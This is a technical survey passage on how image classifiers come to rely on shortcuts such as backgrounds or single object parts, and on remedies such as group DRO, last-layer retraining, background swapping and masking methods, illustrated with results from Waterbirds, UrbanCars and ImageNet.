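In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds benchmark by pasting images of waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of land or water. The table shows the number of training pictures for each combination of bird and background.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
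| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these pictures right, but it would get every picture wrong in two of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%.

Waterbirds is still a standard test. *SAGE* (2026), from September 2026, uses it to compare a new method with older ones.

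### Training for the worst group

The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so they have little effect on the average loss that ordinary training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the largest average loss of any group:

minimise, over the network's weights, max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss on the pictures in group g

Here n_g is the number of pictures in the group. Suppose the average loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for each of the other groups. The average loss over all pictures is 0.07, so ordinary training can lower it only slightly, but the group DRO objective is 2.

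The procedure gives each group a weight, raises the weight when the group's loss is high, and multiplies each picture's gradient by its group's weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. The main extra work is labelling, because someone has to record the background as well as the bird for every training picture, though not for the test pictures.

Group DRO fails if the network memorises its training pictures, because every group's loss then falls close to zero and there is nothing left to rebalance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a much stronger penalty on large weights than usual, which prevents the network from fitting every picture. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

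| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Best settings found | 63.7% | 91.4% |

The strong penalty made ordinary training worse. A network that cannot fit every picture can keep its average loss low by getting the smallest groups wrong.

Even with the penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points higher in training than in testing, compared with 1.0 point higher for the largest group. The researchers corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

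A simpler method, which samples every group equally often, reached 88.0%. Both methods lower average accuracy, and group DRO lowers it from 97.0% to 93.5%.

Group DRO could also reduce the weight of a horse's ear if the training set contained enough horses with hidden ears and someone labelled them, but the result depends on the choice of groups. Suppose horses and other animals are each split by whether a horse-like ear is in view, and all four groups count equally. The ear then no longer predicts the class, so its optimal weight is zero, as it is for the sea. It would be better to split only the horses and keep the other animals in one group. If half of the horses then have hidden ears and 10% of the other pictures show a similar ear, the optimal weight is 2.2, as in the earlier stable example.

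### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that networks which rely on the background have often learned to recognise the object too. If so, only the final weights need to change. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
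2. Keep all the learned features but discard the weights of the last layer.
3. Collect a small set of pictures in which every group is equally common. For Waterbirds, the researchers took these from the validation set, which developers normally use to choose settings.
4. Fit a new last layer to these pictures, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this with ten different balanced samples and average the results.

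To check their suspicion, they first trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Background matches bird in training | Usual test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
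| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks could recognise the birds when no background misled them, even the one trained without any exceptions. All had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped, although the researchers found similar results on other data without this pretraining.

Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmark from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set. It takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for 1.2 million pictures, and it also reduced reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet-9.

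The balance of the small set seems to matter most. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) varied the balance of both the training set and the small set, and found that refitting the last layer tends to beat ordinary training only if the small set is better balanced.

### What refitting leaves in place

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested whether the new last layer keeps the features that detect birds and drops those that detect water. Each neuron in the layer before the class scores computes one feature. For each of these neurons, they made Grad-CAM maps for 50 pictures and measured what share of the highlighted area lay on the background. The neuron's spurious score is the average of these shares and ranges from 0 to 1.

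In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46% to 82% and set 52% of that layer's weights to zero, but the average spurious score fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. In a vision transformer, accuracy rose from 66% to 86% and the score stayed at 0.14. Le and colleagues conclude that refitting changes how the last layer combines neurons but does not remove the spurious features.

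Another test compared refitting with a method that prunes connections throughout the network, using photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign ones. Both methods roughly doubled worst-group accuracy, from 37% to 71% with refitting and to 73% with pruning. Refitting barely changed the average spurious score, from 0.40 to 0.39, while pruning lowered it to 0.18. So a network can become more accurate on the worst group without a large change in where its neurons respond.

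An unchanged score does not prove that the refitted classifier still relies on the water. Suppose one neuron responds to ducks and water, and another responds only to water. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a signal for ducks, although both neurons would have high spurious scores. This cancellation works only while both neurons respond to water in the same way, which they might not do for an unfamiliar kind of water. Grad-CAM maps are also an imperfect guide to what a neuron detects.

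Some components encode both a shortcut and useful information, and the two cannot be cleanly separated. For example, removing connections that encoded the coloured patches lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to about 49%, because those connections also carried information about the disease.

Refitting the final weights to correct an over-emphasised horse's ear would require pictures of horses with hidden ears and a network that had already learned the other parts. The multi-view theory gives a reason to doubt the second condition. If a network has learned wheels but never headlights, no change to its final weights can make it use headlights. The bird experiments tested whether networks had learned the bird as a whole, not each of its parts, so they do not resolve this doubt.

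### Replacing the background

Group DRO and refitting both need some images that show objects without their usual backgrounds. When a dataset has none, developers can make them.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate this in three steps:

1. A small network, the detector, marks which squares of a picture contain the object. For Waterbirds, it learned this from 287 pictures with labels on a 16 by 16 grid.
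2. A second network fills the hole that the object leaves, which produces a complete background.
3. The program resizes, shifts and rotates the object and pastes it onto a background from another picture. It first picks a class at random and then a background from that class, so about half of the landbirds end up on backgrounds from waterbird pictures.

The third step needs no background labels, because the class predicts the background well when the two are strongly linked. The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without the 240 training pictures that have an unusual background. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method also creates new pictures, but it needs an outline of the object in every training picture.

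| Method | Unusual pictures included | Unusual pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Refitting the last layer | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Without the unusual pictures, group DRO and refitting did worse than ordinary training, while background swapping did almost as well as it had with them. Group DRO's figure in the first column is lower than the original study's 91.4%, probably because Roder and Schweighofer did not use group labels to decide when to stop training.

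The quality of the filled-in background matters little. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points. Cutting off part of the object does more harm. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply when the detector learned from labels that missed the bird's edges, but only slightly when the labels included some background. *ForAug* (2025), which recombines objects and backgrounds from ImageNet, found the same asymmetry.

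Background swapping also did well on other benchmarks, but it was not always the best method. On computer-generated pictures of four kinds of vehicle, its worst-group accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training and 87.5% for the method by Chang and colleagues. On a set of generated dog pictures, it had the best result among the trained classifiers in nine of twelve comparisons. CLIP, which was not trained on the task, did even better in several of them, but it scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds.

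Another approach changes the features of a vision-language model before anyone trains a classifier on them. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from the observation that CLIP's list of numbers for a picture is roughly the sum of one list for the object and one for the background. They paste an object onto K random backgrounds and average the resulting lists:

average ≈ object + (1/K) × (background 1 + … + background K)

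As K grows, the second term approaches the same value for every object, so it no longer helps distinguish classes. The researchers then train the model to produce this average for the object on any background.

They tested this on a version of Waterbirds with no unusual pictures in the training set. A simple classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5% with CLIP's original features and 91.8% with the new ones. A control model that learned from the same composite pictures, but with ordinary class labels, reached 71.4%, so random backgrounds account for much, but not all, of the gain. With SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, the new features gave 92.7%. The new features also improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on real photographs of similar-looking birds.

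However, this also makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) argues against suppressing backgrounds because a classifier may need them when the object is ambiguous, like the small, blurred ship described earlier. It cites an experiment in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the pictures that an object-only classifier had got wrong.

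None of these background methods would correct a classifier that relies too much on a horse's ears. A horse on a new background still has its ears, so training on the new pictures would not push the classifier to rely more on the muzzle. Zaazou and Thomas state that their method would not work where the spurious feature is part of the object. A method for object parts would have to hide the ears themselves, as MaskTune would by masking whichever features a trained network relies on most.

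### Finding a shortcut without group labels

Someone has to suspect that a classifier relies on the background before they label or replace it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for the training pictures, only for the validation pictures, or not at all.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, offer a method of the last kind. It looks for shortcuts in the network's own mistakes:

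1. Take pictures that the network has not trained on, and keep those it classifies most confidently.
2. For each class, gather the pictures that the network puts there correctly and those it puts there by mistake. If landbirds on a lake join the ducks, the two sets share the water.
3. Search the network's features for a small set of combinations that is enough to produce the same answer for both sets. This is the suspected shortcut.
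4. Refit the last layer so that it does well with all the features but badly with the suspected shortcut alone.

Apart from a constant, the last step minimises a ratio:

(loss with all features) / (loss with the suspected shortcut alone)

For example, a classifier with losses of 0.20 and 0.40 has a ratio of 0.50. One with losses of 0.25 and 1.00 has a ratio of 0.25, so it scores better under this method, although its ordinary loss is slightly higher.

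ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 80.3% to 90.8%, but refitting the last layer with class labels alone reached 90.3% on the same pictures. The 0.5-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the validation sets in these benchmarks contain a high share of the rare groups, so even a method that ignores group labels benefits from the balance. When Zheng and colleagues took their pictures from the training set instead, ShortcutProbe hardly improved on ordinary training.

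The advantage was clearer on a dataset of celebrity faces, where hair colour is linked to gender. ShortcutProbe reached 83.4%, compared with 72.2% for refitting with class labels. But in a test on chest X-rays, the method still helped when the researchers replaced the suspected shortcut with a random one, so not all of the gain comes from finding the right feature.

ShortcutProbe searches features rather than image regions, so it could in principle find a horse's ear. It would do so only if the ear caused false positives, for example if the network labelled a child with toy ears "horse". It could not find the ear from a horse that the network misses because a hood hides its ears. ShortcutProbe's last step is also too severe for a real part of the object, since it trains the classifier to do badly when only the ear is available.

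### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Waterbirds contains one deliberate shortcut, but ordinary photographs can contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested how suppressing one shortcut affects a classifier's reliance on the others. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for distinguishing city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture has a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25%.

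The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost when one or both cues were misleading.

| Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Refitting, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
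| Refitting, labels for both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Group DRO with only background labels cut the accuracy drop from a misleading background by almost three quarters, but more than doubled the drop from a misleading object. With only object labels, it reduced the drop from a misleading object but raised the drop from a misleading background to 31.4 points. Refitting had smaller effects, both good and bad. When given labels for both cues, neither method increased either drop, but average accuracy under the usual conditions fell from 97.6% to about 90%.

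Methods that guess the groups had the same problem. "Just train twice" trains one network briefly, then trains another with more emphasis on the pictures the first got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first network relied mainly on the background, so its mistakes revealed that shortcut. After two passes, it relied on both cues about equally. With one pass, the method reduced the loss from a misleading background to 8.1 points but raised the loss from a misleading object to 13.3. With two passes, the losses were 23.3 points for a misleading background and 5.3 for a misleading object.

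Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from carton manufacturers. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a similar watermark to every validation picture. The watermark cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and in one example a goldfish was classified as a carton. The models tested lost an average of 10.7 points. Even CLIP lost 4 to 5 points in most versions, and at least one of the large web collections used to train it also contains watermarked cartons.

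Adding random watermarks during training reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy loss from 25.4 to 5.8 points in a version with a refitted last layer. Training with altered backgrounds slightly reduced reliance on backgrounds, but adding the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Li and colleagues say this strengthened the watermark shortcut. The evidence is weak, and much less convincing than the UrbanCars results, because the 6-point difference is only three of the 50 ImageNet validation pictures in that class, and the watermark's effect across all classes did not increase.

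The paper's own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of image alteration, such as changed backgrounds or added watermarks. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three accuracy losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with average accuracy still at 96.7%. But developers have to know in advance which kinds of shortcut to alter.

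The same shift could move weight from a background to an object part. Suppose horses in the training set usually stand in a meadow, and the meadow, ear and muzzle features have the values 3, 2 and 1. By the earlier gradient formula, they contribute to the horse score in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1. The dividing line is at half of the full score. The table shows what happens when background swapping makes the meadow useless and the ear and muzzle have to supply the whole score.

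| Picture | Ordinary training | Background swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Horse on a beach | 36% of full score, missed | 100%, recognised |
| Hooded horse in a meadow | 71%, recognised | 20%, missed |

Background swapping corrects the first error but causes the second, even though the ear's weight relative to the muzzle's stays the same. The second shortcut in UrbanCars was a separate object, not a part of the car, so the study does not show how often this happens with real parts. A developer can check for this problem by testing the classifier on pictures with the ears covered, before and after reducing its reliance on backgrounds.

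## Which training methods make a classifier use more of the object?

A classifier that misses horses wearing hoods because it relies on their ears needs training pictures that it cannot classify correctly from the ears alone. Most methods make such pictures by hiding part of the image and keeping the label. They differ in how they choose which part to hide, and researchers have rarely tested them on named parts such as ears.

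The earlier gradient formula shows why hiding a part can help. The horse classifier that gave the ear a weight of 3 and each other part 0.5 gives a whole horse a score of +2.5, which is a probability p of 0.92. Since (1 − p) is only 0.08, the weights hardly change. When the ears are hidden, the score is −0.5 and (1 − p) is 0.62. Training on that picture therefore raises the weights of the muzzle, mane, body and legs about eight times as much as training on the whole horse, and does not change the ear's weight.

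### Hiding parts at random

Random erasing covers a randomly placed rectangle in a training picture. *Hide-and-Seek* (2018) divides each training picture into a grid and hides random cells, then gives the network whole pictures at test time. Patch-mixing methods such as CutMix replace a rectangle in one training picture with a piece of another and split the label between the two classes in proportion to area. If a piece of a ship picture covers a quarter of a horse picture, the label becomes 75% "horse" and 25% "ship".

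Random hiding takes little computation but often misses the part the classifier relies on. If each cell has a 50% chance of being hidden and a horse's ears lie in two different cells, only a quarter of the altered pictures hide both. In *Attention-based Dropout Layer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe and Shim (2019) therefore hide the region where the network's features respond most strongly. They wanted networks to locate whole objects, because a network that recognises people by their faces tends to mark only the face.

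Hiding the strongest region at every training step significantly lowered classification accuracy, because the network never learned from that region. Choe and Shim hide it only at randomly chosen steps and emphasise it at the rest. Some classes also depend on a single part. For example, the common raven and the white-necked raven differ only in neck colour, so a network cannot learn the difference from a picture with the neck hidden.

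Masking random parts of the object is still standard practice for handling occlusion. Gijzen and colleagues found that a network trained for a particular degree of occlusion works best when tested at a similar degree. Their system estimates how much of the object is covered, masks whatever covers it, and selects the network trained for that amount. This worked better than any single network.

*Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (King, Leeds and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of training networks that locate and label objects, and training on both occluded and unoccluded pictures gave the best results. The earlier stable example suggests why a mixture is sensible. Hiding some of the ears lowered the ear's optimal weight, but if every ear were hidden, the classifier couldn't learn the ear's value at all.

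### Masking what the network already uses

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, use a trained network's own saliency maps to decide what to hide:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Compute a saliency map for each training picture, using a variant of Grad-CAM.
3. Mask every location whose saliency is more than two standard deviations above that picture's average.
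4. Train the network on the masked pictures for one more pass through the data, with small steps.

The limits in the last two steps matter. A lower threshold removed too much of the picture, and a higher one removed very little. Larger steps or more passes made the network lose the useful features it had learned first.

The method is meant for over-emphasised parts as well as backgrounds. The researchers give the example of a network that recognises cows by their ears or skin texture and fails when that part is missing, even though the rest of the cow is visible. In another example, the network relies on the cow's head. Masking the head forces the network to find the next best feature, perhaps skin texture, and the final network should use both.

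On ImageNet, MaskTune lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 78.862% to 78.213%. Accuracy rose sharply for some classes, including "crane" (44% to 82%), "skunk" (49% to 69%) and "projectile, missile" (25% to 80%). Because the average fell, other classes must have lost more in total than these gained. ImageNet also has a class called "missile", so part of the largest gain may come from a shift between two nearly identical labels. MaskTune was not tested on pictures with hidden heads or ears, so these results do not show that the network used more of each object.

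The clearest success involved a spurious feature, a small blue square. The researchers trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and put the square in the corner of 99% of pictures in the first group and 1% in the second. In the biased test, only the second group had squares. MaskTune scored 98.26%, compared with 59.06% for masking random areas. The square is an ideal target because it is small, separate from the digit and easy to find on a saliency map.

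When the pictures had two coloured squares, one round of masking gave 24.68% accuracy on the biased test. A second round that kept the first masks and added new ones raised this to 97.01%. When each round started from unmasked pictures, accuracy stayed at about 30% or lower, presumably because the network could go back to using the first square. A horse classifier that relies on the ears and then the muzzle might similarly need several rounds. The suggested stopping point is when the network can no longer fit the masked training pictures.

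The original and fine-tuned networks can also be combined into a classifier that declines to answer when the product of their probabilities is low. On CIFAR-10, declining about a tenth of the pictures reduced the error rate from 8.96% to 4.74%, about the same as the best earlier method. If the two networks disagree about a hooded horse, that could be a reason to ask a person.

### Roadblocks

A mask cannot hide a digit's colour without also hiding its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Niu and colleagues therefore alter the whole picture instead of covering a region. Their method, Roadblocks, has three parts:

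- The blocked model is an ordinary trained classifier, which stays fixed.
- The autoencoder is a network that takes in a picture and produces an altered copy.
- The explorer model is a new classifier that learns from the altered copies.

Each of the three losses is a mean squared error (MSE):

reconstruction loss = MSE(altered picture, original picture)

roadblock loss = MSE(blocked model's prediction, equal probability for every class)

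accuracy loss = MSE(explorer model's prediction, correct label)

The first two losses train the autoencoder and the third trains the explorer model, in alternation. With two classes, if the blocked model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the roadblock loss is 0.16. It falls to zero when both probabilities are 0.5. The autoencoder learns to remove what the blocked model uses while changing the picture as little as possible, so the explorer model has to use other features.

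The last step combines the two classifiers, so the first shortcut remains available. Like an ensemble under the multi-view theory, the combination can use different sufficient features, but the second classifier does not depend on a lucky random start to find a new one. Developers can add the explorer model to the set of blocked models and train another, although Niu and colleagues found that two classifiers were usually enough.

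The method was tested on three sets of images. In the coloured handwritten digits, the shortcut was colour. In the celebrity faces (CelebA), the task was to detect heavy make-up and the shortcut was gender. In the photographs of six human actions (BAR), the backgrounds in the test set differed from those in training.

| Test | Ordinary training | Roadblocks |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0.5% exceptions in training | 35.19% | 66.64% |
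| Coloured digits, 1% exceptions | 52.09% | 82.04% |
| Coloured digits, 5% exceptions | 82.17% | 88.65% |
| CelebA, all combinations equally common | 62.00% | 79.73% |
| CelebA, unusual combinations only | 33.75% | 64.06% |
| BAR, unusual backgrounds | 49.91% | 69.51% |

Roadblocks helped most when the training set contained few exceptions to the shortcut. ReBias, which uses advance knowledge of the shortcut, did better than roadblocks on the digits but worse on the faces and actions.

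The altered pictures support the explanation for the digits, because the autoencoder repainted them and left their shapes intact. The photographs are harder to interpret, because the autoencoder mostly added noise or blur, around the contours of faces in CelebA and in the surroundings in BAR. Such noise might disrupt the blocked model's predictions without removing the feature, much as an adversarial perturbation does, and the explorer model could then learn the same shortcut again. The gains suggest that this did not happen much, at least for these shortcuts. To find out whether it happens with a horse's ear, one would have to test whether the explorer model recognises horses with covered ears.

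### Replacing the smallest decisive region

Chen, Chen and colleagues argue in *Did Models Sufficient Learn?* (2025) that a classifier should recognise a swan from any one of several parts, but often depends on a single part or on the lake in the background. Their method, subset-selected counterfactual augmentation, searches for a small set of image regions whose removal changes the classifier's prediction.

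For each picture, the method picks the wrong class with the highest score as the rival. It then divides the picture into regions and adds them to the set one at a time. If the correct class is "horse" and the rival is "cow", it chooses the region that most increases this total:

total = a × [P(cow without the set) + 1 − P(cow from the set alone)] + b × [1 − P(horse without the set) + P(horse from the set alone)]

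The constants a and b set the balance between the two brackets. The table gives an example with invented probabilities and a = b = 1.

| Region | Horse and cow, region removed | Horse and cow, region alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.20 and 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.05 | 3.35 |
| Patch of flank | 0.95 and 0.03 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 1.08 |

The search chooses the ears because removing them makes the classifier predict "cow" and because the ears alone are almost enough for it to predict "horse". The search stops when the rival class's probability passes a threshold or the set reaches a maximum size.

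The method fills the hole with a patch of natural background from another picture, because the network could learn to use a hole left black as a new shortcut. It discards altered pictures that do not make the rival class probable enough. The rest keep their correct labels, and the network is trained on them together with the originals.

The table shows accuracy before and after the change in training on 100 ImageNet classes. The two o.o.d. tests use artistic renditions and sketches.

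| Network | i.i.d. test | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, only the last layer trained | 89.50% → 91.14% | 60.94% → 62.59% | 57.56% → 59.07% |
| Vision transformer | 93.45% → 93.82% | 53.15% → 54.94% | 47.81% → 49.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 91.33% → 91.95% | 50.13% → 51.22% | 45.76% → 46.45% |

The gains are consistent but small. With all 1,000 classes, CLIP gained 0.63 points on the i.i.d. test, 0.26 on renditions and 0.41 on sketches. Neither of the o.o.d. tests, renditions and sketches, hides a part or changes only the background, so the experiments do not measure the failure the method was designed to correct. CLIP's features were fixed, so its gains came from reweighting existing features, not from learning to detect new parts.

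The choice of which region to replace affected accuracy. Choosing regions with ordinary Grad-CAM maps raised CLIP's i.i.d. accuracy to only 90.04%. Using a version of Grad-CAM adapted to look for regions that change the answer lowered it to 89.14%, below ordinary training. Other methods that use a saliency map to find an over-emphasised part may therefore also bring little benefit or reduce accuracy.

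A later version of the paper fills the holes with a weighted mixture of coarse detail, blur and average colour instead of patches from other pictures, on the grounds that such patches can distort the picture's meaning. The best way to fill the holes is evidently still unsettled.

### Modelling the whole picture

All the classifiers described so far learn the probability of a class given a picture. They can stop learning once a few features make that probability high. A generative classifier instead learns how probable the picture is for each class, and chooses the class for which

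P(picture | class) × P(class)

is largest. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this makes shortcuts less attractive. A model that has learned only that ships come with water still predicts the rest of the picture badly, so it has to learn about hulls too.

For images, they use diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they add noise to it and have the model predict that noise once for each class, such as "ship", assuming each time that the picture shows that class. They repeat this with many noise samples and choose the class whose predictions have the smallest average squared error.

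A classifier that learns all the features can still weight them unequally. In a toy experiment, the core feature varied only slightly within each class and the spurious feature matched the class 90% of the time. A simple generative classifier gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands. When the core feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the linear one on both i.i.d. and o.o.d. data. The generative classifier gives more weight to features that are consistent within a class, so it may not help with parts whose appearance varies.

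The next table compares generative classifiers with ordinary training. The shifted tests measure worst-group accuracy, accuracy on new data sources, or both.

| Benchmark | i.i.d., ordinary | i.i.d., generative | Shifted, ordinary | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
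| FMoW, satellite pictures | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments, text | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifted tests but had lower i.i.d. accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. During training on CivilComments, the measured gradient from typical examples soon vanished for the ordinary classifier, as expected from the (1 − p) factor, but persisted and rose slightly for the generative one.

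The researchers trained all the Waterbirds classifiers from scratch and chose their settings without group labels, which is why ordinary training reached only 32.2%. Refitting the last layer of a pretrained network had already done better than the generative classifier. Its diffusion model also worked on images compressed by a pretrained encoder. With a simple compression method that used no pretraining, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above ordinary training.

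Li and colleagues call the amount of computation currently needed for classification "impractically high". On the two-class image benchmarks, the method tried 100 noise samples per class, so each picture took 200 runs of a network with 395 million parameters. At the same rate, 1,000 classes would take 100,000 runs. Training takes about three days on one graphics processor. The ordinary ResNet-50 has only 26 million parameters, but larger ordinary networks did not close the gap in accuracy.

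Generative classifiers do not hide any of the image, so they avoid the risk of masking an essential part of the object, but none of these benchmarks tests objects with hidden parts. Good results on Waterbirds suggest that a model relies less on backgrounds, but do not show that it would recognise a horse wearing a hood.

### Does hiding a part increase reliance on the background?

Hiding the ear during training may make the classifier rely on the meadow instead of the muzzle, which would be another case of the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. In the previous section's example, the meadow, ear and muzzle features had the values 3, 2 and 1. If the ear is hidden and the horses still stand in meadows, the gradient formula predicts that the newly learned part of the score will come from the meadow and the muzzle in the ratio 9 to 1.

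Choe and Shim found that hiding the most useful part of an object can lead a network to learn the background for ImageNet classes such as "snowmobile", but not for bird species. This is probably because snow helps to separate snowmobiles from most other classes, while a branch or a patch of sky does little to identify a bird's species. *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention* (2018) reports that when a method repeatedly erases the strongest region, its attention spreads into areas that belong to no object as training continues. This makes it hard to know when to stop.

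Patch mixing can also reinforce background shortcuts. If the patch taken from a ship picture contains only water, the mixed image is still labelled partly "ship", which rewards the network for using the water.

Tests on ImageNet-9 have not found a general increase in reliance on backgrounds. The table shows accuracy when each object appears on a background from a random class. The rows use different networks and training pictures, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

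| Method | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| MaskTune | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| Roadblocks | 66.3% | 70.2% |
| Random erasing (Cutout) | 77.1% | 76.9% |
| CutMix | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| MiMu | 77.1% | 80.2% |

The last three rows come from *MiMu* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a large vision transformer on pictures with added watermarks. The losses from random erasing and CutMix amount to about ten of 4,185 test pictures, so neither method clearly helped or harmed.

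MiMu, their own method, trains one network with a penalty for confident mistakes. It then trains a second network while randomly masking about 10% of the positions the transformer attends to. The mask may miss a strong shortcut, so MiMu also aligns the second network's attention with the first's. Most of the gain came before any masking, since the first network alone reached 79.5%. On pictures with misleading watermarks, the first network scored slightly higher than the second, at 80.7% against 80.4%.

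MaskTune's gain is also uncertain evidence, because some or all of it may come from ImageNet pretraining, which itself reduces reliance on backgrounds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues started from a pretrained network but took the baseline figures from Xiao and colleagues, who had trained theirs only on the nine classes. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds shrank by less than 2 points.

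More fundamentally, these tests do not isolate the case that the objection is about. MaskTune and Roadblocks hide whatever the first network uses most. If that is the background, as it often is in ImageNet-9, hiding it pushes the network towards the object. But if the network relies mainly on an object part, hiding that part can leave the background as the easiest alternative. Neither study selected such a network and measured its reliance on the background before and after masking. Counterfactual augmentation was not tested this way either, and it had no background-swap test at all.

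Using the background more may be justified when little of the object is visible. King and colleagues improved detection of occluded objects by using scene information, either to choose a specialised network or to adjust the scores for each object.

### Combining the two remedies

A combined method would have to hide parts of the object while making the background uninformative. Suppose that training in the example above gives every horse a random background and hides the ears in half of the pictures. At the first step, the weights on the ear and the muzzle grow equally fast, because the ear feature is twice as strong but present half as often. The network soon classifies the horses with visible ears confidently, so most of the later gradient comes from the horses with hidden ears and increases the muzzle's weight. The network therefore uses both the muzzle and the ear, and it gives the meadow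 no weight because the backgrounds are random.

Keeping a classifier from using the background requires knowing where the object is. *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention* proposes telling the network which areas are background, so that it looks for new features on the object. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) applies early and late masking to the background, using outlines from a network trained to separate objects from their surroundings. As with object parts, early masking seems safer, because by the later stage the features at a horse's location may already contain information about the meadow around it.

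The hidden regions should also vary in shape and sometimes cover unimportant areas, or the network may learn to recognise the hidden region itself. Some training pictures should show the whole object. Classes that differ in only one part, such as the two ravens, may need that part left visible more often.

Testing hidden parts and changed backgrounds separately would miss some shortcuts. A classifier that can recognise a horse by either its ears or the meadow around it would still recognise a horse with covered ears in a meadow and one with visible ears on a beach. It would fail only on a horse with covered ears on a beach, and none of these studies tested that combination.
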